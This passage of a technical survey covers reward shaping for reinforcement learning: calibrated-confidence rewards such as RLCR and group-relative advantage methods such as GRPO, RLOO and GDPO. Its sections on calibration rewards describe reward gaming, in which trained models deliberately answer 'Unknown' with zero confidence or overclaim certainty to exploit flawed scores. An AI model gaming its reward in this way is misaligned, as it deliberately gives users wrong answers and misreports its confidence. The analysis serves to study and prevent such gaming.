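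A developer can allow a limited trade of success for quality by setting a minimum success rate $c$ and maximizing $Q$ subject to $J \ge c$. A standard method is to maximize $Q + \mu(J - c)$, raising $\mu$ when success is below the minimum and lowering it when success is above. Dividing by $\mu$ gives the additive reward with a weight of $1/\mu$, minus the constant $c$, so this method adjusts the weight automatically.

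If the success rate must be at least 88%, the best policy in the running example uses method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time, for a success rate of 0.88 and a mean quality of 0.48. No fixed weight makes this mixture the only best policy. The best policy always uses A when the weight is below 0.071 and always uses B when it is above, and all mixtures tie at exactly that value. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that constrained problems may require randomizing in this way, whereas lexicographic problems always have a deterministic optimum if future rewards are discounted.

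A constraint on average success also doesn't protect hard scenes, because the policy can make up for failures there by succeeding more often on easy ones. To set the minimum, the developer needs to know what success rate is attainable. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) sets it by comparison, requiring a policy trained on the task and heuristic rewards together to do at least as well on the task as one trained on the heuristic reward alone. For a contact score that baseline would be useless, since a policy trained only to avoid contact would never move. A policy trained only on success would be a better baseline, but it would require a second training run.

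The remaining option is to reduce the weight during training, as PIES does with its weight on advice. If the policy keeps up with the changing reward, the absolute bound shrinks with $\lambda$, and once $\lambda$ is below the gap the loss is zero. Similarly, the second family of algorithms from Skalse, Hammond and colleagues updates the policy for the secondary objective at a learning rate that becomes vanishingly small relative to the rate for the primary one.

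If the weight reaches zero, however, the reward no longer maintains the quality that the policy has learned. An arm that has learned not to shove the pot gets no more reward than one that shoves it, so it may start shoving again. Stopping at a small positive weight avoids this.

Like ACOER, some other methods for shortening answers tie the length penalty to accuracy. Short-RL, described in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, switches the penalty off if accuracy in a batch drops. *When to Continue Thinking* increases its penalty as accuracy rises above the threshold. Raising the weight as the model improves makes sense on hard tasks, although the bounds may seem to recommend the opposite. If the weight is $0.2J^*$ instead of 0.2, the additive reward can lower the success rate by at most a fifth of its best value. On the task with $J^* = 0.05$, the weight would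 be 0.01, so an idle arm would earn 0.01 and one that attempts the task would earn at least 0.05.

For methods A and B, the alternatives lead to these final policies.

| Objective | Final policy | Success | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.2 | Always B | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Fixed weight of 0.05 | Always A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Lexicographic, success first | Always A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Success of at least 0.88 | A 60%, B 40% | 0.88 | 0.48 |
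| Weight falling from 0.2 to 0.01 | B at first, then A | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Three of the five objectives don't improve quality, because in this example a method can be gentler only by succeeding less often. If a third method matched A's success rate with a mean quality of 0.5, it would be the best choice under all three.

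## Rewarding calibrated confidence without losing accuracy

A quality score for calibrated confidence doesn't need a small weight, even though success is uncertain. If a language model answers a question and estimates how likely its answer is to be right, a developer can score that estimate with a weight as high as 1, and the answer most likely to be right still earns the highest reward on average.

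A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9, about nine in ten should be correct. With $y$ as the outcome reward and $c$ as the stated confidence, this means

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid c = v\,] = v \quad \text{for every } v.$$

Training on correctness alone doesn't encourage calibrated confidence, because a wrong answer scores 0 whether the model presents it as a guess or as a certainty. Models trained this way become overconfident. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out that confident mistakes then pass through any system that filters answers by confidence.

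### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a loss $S(c,y)$ to each confidence $c$ and outcome $y$. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected loss is $p\,S(c,1) + (1-p)\,S(c,0)$. The rule is proper if reporting $c = p$ always minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

Some reasonable-looking losses aren't proper. With the absolute error $|c-y|$, the expected loss is $p + (1-2p)c$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right this is $0.7 - 0.4c$, so the model does best by claiming certainty. The squared error, known as the Brier score, is strictly proper:

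$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

So is the log score, which is $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

Neither score can serve as the whole reward. The term $p(1-p)$ is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

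### Why the likeliest answer wins

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the Brier score with a reward for correctness. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

$$R = y - (c-y)^2.$$

The expected reward is $p$ minus the expected Brier loss:

$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The best report is $c = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.81 on average and one with an 85% chance earns about 0.72, so this reward preserves the five-point difference that training gave up for quality with methods A and B.

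In the additive form, RLCR has quality $q = 1-(c-y)^2$ and weight 1, apart from a constant. The absolute bound would allow it to lose all of its accuracy. It loses none because quality depends on the chance of success itself. Switching from an answer with probability $p$ to a worse one with probability $p'$ costs $p - p'$ in correctness and reduces the Brier loss by

$$p(1-p) - p'(1-p') = (p-p')(1-p-p'),$$

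which is never more than $p - p'$.

A mathematical answer is either right or wrong, and nothing about that is random. Damani and colleagues note that the probability $p$ describes what the model can work out about its answer.

### When a wrong answer earns more

With a weight of $\lambda$ on the Brier score, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct and honestly reported confidence has an expected reward of $p - \lambda p(1-p)$. At $\lambda = 2$ this equals $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and one half. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if reported with zero confidence, so it beats any answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct. For any weight above 1, the threshold is $1 - 1/\lambda$, so even at a weight of 1.1 a policy earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer when its best answer has less than a 9% chance of being correct.

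With the log score, an honest report is worth

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative below about 65%.

| Chance of being right | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

A larger reward for correctness reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If a right answer earns $M$ points before the log loss, lowering $p$ still raises the value whenever $p$ is below $1/(1+e^M)$. With $M = 5$, that is about 0.7%. Tan and colleagues suggest also limiting confidence to a range that excludes such extreme values.

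### The condition on the reward

Write $f(c)$ for the reward when the answer is right and $g(c)$ for the reward when it is wrong. An honest report is worth $W(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. A small rise in $p$ makes the first reward more likely and the second less likely. It also changes the report, but that has no first-order effect because the report was already the best one. Therefore

$$W'(p) = f(p) - g(p).$$

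Likelier answers earn more if, at every level of confidence, being right pays more than being wrong. (A tie at a single point, such as zero confidence under RLCR, does no harm.)

Damani and colleagues express the same condition as a requirement that $S(p,1) - S(p,0)$ never exceed the reward for correctness. The size of the bound therefore matters, although they summarize the condition by saying that any bounded proper score works. The Brier score with a weight of 2 is bounded but fails the condition, because at zero confidence a right answer receives $1 - 2 = -1$ and a wrong one receives 0.

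Tan and colleagues extend the result to rewards whose correctness bonus varies with confidence. Under a proper scoring rule, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, so the designer only has to compare them at the lowest confidence. This compares the worst success with the best failure, so the condition is success dominance with ties allowed. Success dominance is enough here, unlike in the example of the bold and careful ways of moving the can, because the quality score is itself a proper scoring rule for success.

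Their analysis also shows that an unlimited penalty can be safe. One of their rewards gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1, yet a wrong answer never scores higher than a right one. The log score fails because it also gives an unlimited penalty to right answers stated with low confidence.

In a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above $t$. Tan and colleagues show that, apart from constant offsets, averaging such quizzes over different thresholds produces all the safe rewards. RLCR is the average when $t$ has probability density $2(1-t)$ and the model answers whenever $c$ exceeds $t$. None of these quizzes rewards a deliberate mistake, so their average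 doesn't either.

### Choosing how to solve the problem

The theorem compares possible answers when the model writes one down. It doesn't cover the earlier choice of how to solve the problem. Suppose one method is right 70% of the time, with no sign of when it has failed. Another is right only 60% of the time, but ends with a check that shows whether the answer is correct. Under RLCR, the first method's average reward is $0.7^2 = 0.49$. The second gets 1 when the check passes and 0 when it fails, so RLCR gives the less accurate method a higher average reward, 0.6.

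This happens because the average of $p^2$ is the square of the average $p$ plus the variance of $p$, so the reward favors methods that reveal which answers are right. Many users would also prefer the second method, but a developer who wants to protect accuracy needs a smaller weight $\lambda$. The first method earns the higher reward only if $0.7 - 0.21\lambda > 0.6$, or $\lambda$ is below about 0.48.

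### Results with RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the key paragraphs so that some questions were much harder than others. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer.

Expected calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged here over ten bins of answers grouped by confidence. It was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the correctness reward alone. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the correctness reward alone.

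A model that always reported a confidence of 0.62 would also have had a low calibration error, so it also matters whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With RLCR, a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for correctness-only training. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error only to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09.

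After training on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy on mathematics with a calibration error of 0.10, while training with the success-or-failure reward alone reached 72.9% with a calibration error of 0.26. Damani and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model first on 500 examples with analyses written by a stronger model. On mathematics, this variant had a slightly lower calibration error, 0.08, and 72.2% accuracy. On other kinds of questions, its accuracy was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the fine-tuning and 47.8% for the untrained model. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of its earlier abilities, which is plausible because both variants used the same calibration reward.

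A separate classifier that predicts whether each answer is right can't affect accuracy. One such classifier had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on six other datasets, close to RLCR's 0.21. This approach requires training and running a second model of the same size.

Tan and colleagues tested what happens when the reward violates the condition. These are some of their accuracy figures, in percent, for the 3-billion-parameter model. In this version of HotpotQA, two sources were missing from each question.

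| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Brier, weight 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Brier, weight 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| $c$ if right, $c + \ln(1-c)$ if wrong | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 33.1 | 31.7 |

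Compared with correctness-only training on HotpotQA, the unsafe rewards did the most damage on the hard questions, where giving up is in theory most advantageous. The model learned to give replies such as "Unknown" with zero confidence. On BigMath, a weight of 2 did almost no harm, so the model doesn't always learn to exploit the loophole. The reward in the last row meets the condition, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems still fell by 20 points.

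### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for a second number $r$, its confidence that the reasoning is sound. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$R = y - (c-y)^2 - \begin{cases} a\,(c-r)^2 & \text{if right,} \\ b\,r^2 & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when the model assigns low confidence to the reasoning behind it, and the second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a mistake.

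Lee and Lee support the reward with experiments rather than a theorem, but the same derivation works. If $a = b$, the best report and its value are

$$c = \frac{p}{1 + a\,p(1-p)}, \qquad W(p) = \frac{p^2}{1 + a\,p(1-p)}.$$

The value still rises with $p$, so the most likely answer is still the best choice, but the best confidence to report is now slightly below $p$. With $a = 0.5$, a model with an even chance of being right should report 0.44.

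They trained three models on mathematics. The table gives accuracy on mathematical benchmarks, with calibration error in brackets.

| Model | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% (0.40) | 54.8% (0.22) | 56.5% (0.18) |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% (0.32) | 66.0% (0.16) | 66.1% (0.15) |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% (0.35) | 52.1% (0.29) | 56.7% (0.25) |

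RL-ARC recovered much of the accuracy that RLCR lost on two of the models. The improvement probably comes from how training proceeds rather than from a different optimum. With only one of the two penalties, the model could avoid it completely by setting $r = c$ or $r = 0$, so the best answer and confidence would be the same as under RLCR. But on unfamiliar kinds of questions, either penalty alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 46.0% to above 47%.

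### Conflict during training

RLCR's theorem describes the best policy, which training may not reach. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Lee and Lee, RLCR's average accuracy on the kind of problem used for training was always somewhat lower than that of correctness-only training. Two other comparisons from 2026 found the same.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of accuracy to conflicting gradients. Suppose a model is overconfident on a question, and its more confident attempts are more often right. Making the right attempts more likely then raises its average confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it. They prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions in this case.

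However, their proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although that accuracy rises as right attempts become more likely. RLCR's Brier term also behaves differently, pushing an overconfident model towards right answers. At a confidence of 0.9, for example, it subtracts 0.01 from a right answer and 0.81 from a wrong one. It favors wrong answers only when confidence is below 0.5, where the correctness reward outweighs it. The proposition therefore probably doesn't explain RLCR's losses.

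A more likely cause is that the whole attempt receives a single reward. Under RLCR, a right answer receives 0.99 with a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.51 with a confidence of 0.3. If most attempts in the group receive 0.99, the 0.51 attempt falls below the average, and the update makes both its correct reasoning and its poor confidence estimate less likely.

Ma and colleagues avoid this with DCPO, which rewards the confidence separately from the reasoning and answer. The reasoning and answer get the correctness reward. The confidence gets the negative of its absolute distance from a target that mixes the attempt's own outcome with the group's success rate. Absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule for a single outcome, but including the group's success rate moves the target closer to $p$.

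On five mathematical benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8% with DCPO and 56.5% with RLCR. Correctness-only training scored 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, so RLCR lost only about one point in a like-for-like comparison. Ma and colleagues emphasize a larger drop on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that contest has just 30 problems, so the drop is about two problems. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v5, RLCR scored 26.7%, compared with 32.0% for correctness-only training and 31.4% for DCPO.

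Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds. RLCR averaged 68.2% against 70.6% on mathematics and 55.3% against 58.1% on code. Each gap is only about twice the uncertainty between runs, but both are in the same direction as the other results.

They blame the way the model states its confidence. The model samples a number as text, so the number varies between attempts, and this variance adds to the expected squared loss on top of the error in the average report. Their method, CREDO, instead calculates confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens and adjusts it directly by regression. The Brier loss is no longer part of the answer's reward, although both still train the same parameters. CREDO had the highest accuracy and the best calibration in both domains. It also gives extra weight to attempts whose outcome differed most from the model's confidence.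 Removing this weighting caused the largest drop in accuracy on code, so separating the two objectives accounts for only part of the gain.

Calibration training can also accompany better task performance. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains a model on the gap between its forecast of its own success and the checker's verdict. Performance and calibration both improved on single-turn tasks and a multi-turn assistant task, across several model sizes.

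## Turning shaped rewards into advantages

As with RLCR, any quality score can make a correct answer less likely when the training algorithm compares attempts with each other. This can happen even if every success gets a higher reward than every failure. Some failures can also become more likely.

Group-relative methods sample $G$ attempts at the same prompt or scene and turn their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ into advantages. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar R$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

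$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each attempt with the mean of the others and doesn't divide:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

The RLOO advantage always equals $R_i - \bar R$ times $G/(G-1)$, so the two methods give every advantage the same sign and differ only in size. If one attempt in eight succeeds and the reward is $y$ alone, RLOO gives the success 1 and each failure −0.14, while GRPO gives them 2.65 and −0.38. (Both methods usually also limit how far one update can move the policy, which the calculations below ignore.)

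### Groups with only one outcome

Under a binary reward, a same-outcome group has only zero advantages, and the algorithm has to replace it. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ in a given scene, the expected number of attempts per informative group, meaning one with some non-zero advantage, is

$$C_{\text{binary}} = \frac{G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}.$$

Deng and colleagues prove that adding $\lambda q$ with $0 < \lambda < 1$ never raises this cost. A mixed group can't tie, because every success outscores every failure. A same-outcome group ties only if all its quality scores coincide. Let $t_1$ be the probability of such a tie when all attempts succeed, and $t_0$ the probability when all fail. The cost becomes

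$$C_{\text{combined}} = \frac{G}{1 - p^G t_1 - (1-p)^G t_0} \le C_{\text{binary}}.$$

If quality scores never tie, every group is informative, so an informative group takes $G$ attempts. At a success rate of 0.1, getting one with the binary reward takes on average 1.76 times as many attempts with groups of eight, and 2.91 times as many with groups of four.

The saving is smaller in larger groups because their attempts seldom all succeed or all fail. At the same success rate, this happens in only about 3% of groups of 32. When Deng and colleagues varied the group size but kept 512 attempts per update, the quality score helped most with groups of eight, less with 16 and hardly at all with 32. Ties also reduce the saving. If 90% of successes are flawless, about 43% of all-success groups of eight contain only flawless attempts, so their scores still tie.

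The theorem counts usable groups, whatever the policy learns from them. A random score does perfectly by this count because it never ties, yet training with one never matched success-only training on Lift Pot. In a rescued group, where every attempt has the same $y$, the outcome cancels and RLOO gives

$$A_i = \lambda\Big(q_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} q_j\Big).$$

So the group provides information only about quality. Among eight failures, for example, an arm that stays idle gets the highest advantage or ties for it. Rescued groups raise the success rate only if learning cleaner behavior also makes the policy succeed more often.

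### Small differences with full-size advantages

In a same-outcome group, all the variation in reward comes from $\lambda q$, so the standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_q$. Under GRPO the weight then cancels:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{\lambda(q_i - \bar q)}{\lambda\,\sigma_q} = \frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sigma_q}.$$

A weight of 0.002 produces the same update as a weight of 0.2. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but it matters only when the rewards are almost identical.)

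The size of the quality differences also cancels in GRPO. Suppose all eight attempts place the can, seven without touching anything else and one after grazing the pot at 0.06 newton-seconds, which gives it a quality of 0.99. GRPO gives the grazing attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as a lone failure among seven successes gets under the binary reward. With RLOO and $\lambda = 0.2$, the grazing attempt gets −0.002, while the lone failure under the binary reward gets −1.

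This problem grows as the policy improves, because more groups contain only successes. More of each update then concerns quality, and the designer can't reduce that share by lowering $\lambda$. The same cancellation in all-failure groups may help explain why Lee and colleagues' training collapsed with even a tiny length weight on wrong answers. Deng and colleagues chose RLOO to avoid this cancellation.

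### Updates that contradict the outcome

RLOO keeps $\lambda$, but its advantages can still have the wrong sign. For example, with $\lambda = 0.2$, one of eight attempts might place the can but slam into the pot, for a reward of 1. Another might drop the can without touching anything else, for 0.2, while the other six slam into the pot and drop the can, for 0. RLOO compares the second attempt's 0.2 with the mean of the other seven rewards, which is $1/7$, or about 0.143. That failed attempt therefore has an advantage of +0.057, and the update makes it more likely.

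The reverse happens in a group with six clean successes at 1.2, one clean failure at 0.2 and one careless success at 1. The other seven rewards average 1.057, so the careless success has an advantage of −0.057 and the update makes it less likely.

A small enough weight rules out both cases. The following limit is derived here from the two formulas, not taken from a paper. Suppose a mixed group has $k$ successes, with $k$ between 1 and $G-1$. A failure scores at most $\lambda$ and its rivals average at least $k/(G-1)$. A success scores at least 1 and its rivals average at most $(k-1)/(G-1) + \lambda$. Under RLOO, therefore,

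$$A_{\text{failure}} \le \lambda - \frac{k}{G-1}, \qquad A_{\text{success}} \ge \frac{G-k}{G-1} - \lambda.$$

The tightest cases are a lone success and a lone failure, and both give the same condition:

$$\lambda \le \frac{1}{G-1}.$$

Under this limit, no failure in a mixed group has a positive advantage and no success has a negative one, whatever the quality scores. GRPO's advantages have the same signs as RLOO's, so the limit works for both. Larger groups waste fewer attempts but require a smaller weight. The maximum is $1/3$ for groups of four, $1/7$ for groups of eight and $1/31$ for groups of 32.

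With $G = 8$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, signs can flip only in groups with a single success or a single failure. Even then, the mix of scores must be unusual. In a group with one success, for example, a failure with a perfect quality score gets a positive advantage only if the other seven quality scores add up to less than 2. At a weight of 0.9, failures can have positive advantages in groups with as many as six successes. The success-only reward $y(1+\lambda q)$ gives failures 0, so they never get a positive advantage in a mixed group. By the same argument, the weight can be slightly larger, up to $1/(G-2)$, before a success can get a negative advantage.

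The rule doesn't apply when every attempt in a group has the same outcome. If quality varies at all within such a group, some advantages are positive and others negative, no matter how small the weight on quality is. Training then always makes the highest-quality of eight failures more likely and the lowest-quality of eight successes less likely.

*GDEPO* (2026) also proves that a correct answer can get a negative advantage once other scores are added to correctness. In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider this the main reason length penalties reduce accuracy. In their example, three of six answers are correct, and a length penalty reduces the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct answer's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17.

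The rewards in that example match Arora and Zanette's formula with $\alpha = 1$, which is an extreme weight, since the largest they tested was 0.4. At 0.4, the longest correct answer would score 0.68 against a group mean of 0.40, so its advantage would stay positive. At ordinary weights, a correct answer's advantage is more likely to turn negative when nearly every answer in the group is correct.

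### What a changed advantage optimizes

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, worked out which objective an algorithm climbs when someone alters its advantages. They assume a binary reward and very large groups. Let $\rho$ be the success rate on one prompt, and let $A_+$ and $A_-$ be the advantages of right and wrong answers, which may depend on $\rho$. The algorithm then maximizes the average over prompts of a function $F(\rho)$. Written in terms of advantages, their formula for its slope is

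$$F'(\rho) = A_+(\rho) - A_-(\rho).$$

For RLOO the gap between the two advantages is 1, so $F(\rho) = \rho$ and the algorithm maximizes the success rate itself. For GRPO the gap is $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, which gives

$$F(\rho) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}.$$

This function rises with $\rho$, so it doesn't change which policy is best on any single prompt. But it changes the trade-off between prompts, because an extra percentage point of success counts about five times as much at a success rate of 1% or 99% as at 50%. Suppose a model can either solve two prompts 80% of the time each, or solve one every time and the other 58% of the time. The average success rates are 80% and 79%, but the averages of $F$ are 2.21 and 2.44. GRPO's objective is therefore higher for the policy that succeeds less often, even without a quality score.

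The formula also makes the flipped signs less worrying. Only the gap between the advantages affects the objective, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. Similarly, when RLOO is used with a shaped reward, the average reward of the other attempts in the group doesn't depend on the attempt being scored. It therefore cancels in expectation, as a potential does, and the average update is exactly $\nabla J + \lambda\nabla Q$. A clean failure can gain in one group without training heading towards failure, because other groups correct for it on average.

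The signs of the advantages still matter because each update uses a limited sample. If the policy rarely succeeds in a particular way and one update makes that way less likely, it may be a long time before another sample includes it. Sign flips are probably tolerable when clean attempts also tend to succeed. Deng and colleagues got good results on their robot tasks with weights of 0.2 (their default), 0.5 and 0.9, all above the limit of $1/7$ for groups of eight.

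Dividing by the standard deviation is a more basic problem because it changes the objective. The absolute bound, which limits lost success to $\lambda$, applies to RLOO's objective but not to GRPO's, because GRPO's updates from same-outcome groups don't depend on $\lambda$.

### Changing the baseline or the signs

The simplest way to prevent flips is to leave the quality score out of mixed groups. But Deng and colleagues found that using the score in every group nearly doubled the success rate compared with using it only in same-outcome groups or only in all-failure groups, so the quality differences within mixed groups seem worth keeping.

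Another option is to raise the baseline. Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, trained a language model to judge which of two programs was correct, using graded rewards. In an early batch of 64 prompts with eight attempts each, 18% of attempts were failures with a positive advantage. Their method, correctness relative policy optimization (CoRPO), replaces the mean with

$$b = \max(R_{\min},\, \bar R),$$

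where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct. Failures score below $R_{\min}$, so their advantage is always negative, even in an all-failure group. Once the group's average exceeds $R_{\min}$, the baseline is the ordinary mean again and successes compete with each other.

For $y + 0.2q$, the obvious threshold is 1, the reward of the worst success. In a mostly failing group, a careless success would then get an advantage of 0 and a clean one 0.2, while failures would get between −0.8 and −1. Almost all of the update would go toward making failures less likely. Any threshold from 0.2 to 1 also keeps failures from getting a positive advantage, and a threshold of 0.6 would give every success in such a group at least 0.4. CoRPO can still make a careless success less likely when the group's average is above 1.

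CoRPO subtracts the same baseline from every attempt in a group, so the gap between right and wrong answers stays the same. With large groups it should therefore have the same objective as RLOO, and any benefit would have to come from how training behaves with small samples. Garg and Venkatesh report that CoRPO did better than GRPO on unfamiliar kinds of problems but learned the training task more slowly because its updates were smaller. Their three test sets contained only 98 to 196 examples each.

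Li and colleagues avoid flips by comparing correct answers only with each other. Their method, decoupled reward policy optimization (DRPO), makes every correct answer more likely, with more weight on shorter ones, and handles wrong answers in a separate term that ignores length. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DRPO gave 77% shorter answers on GSM8K and lost 1.1% in accuracy. The next-best method shortened answers by 68% and lost 4.3% in accuracy.

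A designer can also clip the advantages directly. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a lower limit on the advantage of correct answers and an upper limit on that of wrong ones. If both limits are zero, a correct answer can't get a negative advantage, nor a wrong answer a positive one. Unlike subtracting a shared baseline, clipping changes the gaps between attempts. In a group where every attempt succeeds, rough attempts get zero instead of a negative advantage while clean ones keep their positive advantage, which weakens the incentive to be gentle.

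### Normalizing each score separately

Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as RLOO does, restores both $\lambda$ and the size of quality differences. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, keep the division but apply it to each reward separately. Applied to success and quality, their method gives

$$A_i = \frac{y_i - \bar y}{\sigma_y} + \lambda\,\frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sigma_q},$$

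where a term is zero if its score doesn't vary. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

GDPO is meant to keep information that GRPO discards when it normalizes a sum of rewards. Suppose a group has two attempts, each scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. GRPO gives the better attempt an advantage of 0.71 and the worse one −0.71, whether the better attempt wins on one reward or both. GDPO gives the same advantages for a win on one reward, but 1.41 and −1.41 for a win on both.

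With GDPO, $\lambda$ no longer cancels within a same-outcome group, but GDPO still inflates small quality differences. The graze at 0.06 newton-seconds gets an advantage of $0.2 \times -2.65 = -0.53$ before the final rescaling, compared with $-0.002$ under RLOO.

GDPO has the same sign rule as RLOO. In a group with one success, each failure gets $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$ for its outcome and at most $\lambda\sqrt{G-1}$ for its quality, so no failure gets a positive advantage if $\lambda \le 1/(G-1)$. The argument for successes is symmetrical. But above that limit, GDPO flips signs much more easily than RLOO. Suppose $\lambda = 0.2$ and one attempt in eight succeeds. If one failure has a quality of 0.51 and the other seven attempts all have a quality of 0.50, that failure gets $-0.38 + 0.53 = +0.15$.

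Liu and colleagues report that GDPO outperformed GRPO on calling software tools, mathematics and code. In five runs on the tool task, GDPO scored higher on both correctness and format. GRPO without the division matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the format. On AIME, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and more of its answers stayed within the length limit.

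When one reward was much easier to earn than the other, though, the model often concentrated on it regardless of the weights. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better. For a quality score, that means using the success-only form, which adds the score only when the attempt succeeds.

### Thresholds and ranks

A language model judge's scores may be too unreliable for their exact size to mean much. In *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026), a 30-billion-parameter model scored eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, scoring each answer 16 times. The median agreement between the resulting rankings was 0.61, where 1 means they were identical every time.

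Their method, ordinal decomposition for robust policy optimization, turns a score from 1 to $K$ into a series of yes-or-no questions: did the answer reach level 1, level 2 and so on? Each level gets its own advantage, and the method adds them up:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[R_i \ge k] - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the share of the group that reached level $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation at that level, and $w_k$ is a weight. If the judge gives a 10 to an answer that deserves a 7, the mistake affects only levels 8 to 10. The suggested weights are smaller for levels that almost all or almost none of the answers reached, which counteracts the inflation from dividing by a small $\sigma_k$.

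To combine success and quality this way, a designer could use three levels: failure, success and clean success. A failure stays at the lowest level, so its advantage can't be positive. A careless success can still have a negative advantage. With equal weights and a group of six clean successes, one careless success and one failure, the careless success gets +0.38 for succeeding and −1.73 for not being clean.

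Patel and colleagues also show that GRPO's updates on a score with more than two levels don't, in general, follow the gradient of any single objective, but that they do when the levels are separated. For equally spaced levels and equal weights, this objective is proportional to the sum of $\arcsin\sqrt{P_k}$ over the levels, where $P_k$ is the probability of reaching level $k$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found a similar result for a binary reward. With the suggested weights, the measured gains were modest, and average scores on three benchmarks rose by 1.2% to 3.3% relative to the same methods without the levels.

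Niu and colleagues use ranks instead. They sort the answers in a group by correctness, then by length in coarse steps, and then by a reward model's preference. With $r_i = 1$ for the best answer and $r_{\max}$ for the worst, the reward is

$$R_i = y_i + \tau\tanh\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r_i} - 1\right).$$

The bonus lies between 0 and $\tau$, so this is the additive reward with a rank-based quality score. Keeping $\tau \le 1/(G-1)$ is therefore enough to keep the signs of the advantages consistent in mixed groups. The limit can be looser because correct answers always rank first. In a group of eight with no tied ranks, no sign flips until $\tau$ exceeds about 0.28.

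A second version uses only the rank, scaled from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst. If one of eight answers is correct, the three best wrong answers score above the group's average, so training makes them more likely. Niu and colleagues found this version slightly less accurate than the first on problems with checkable answers.

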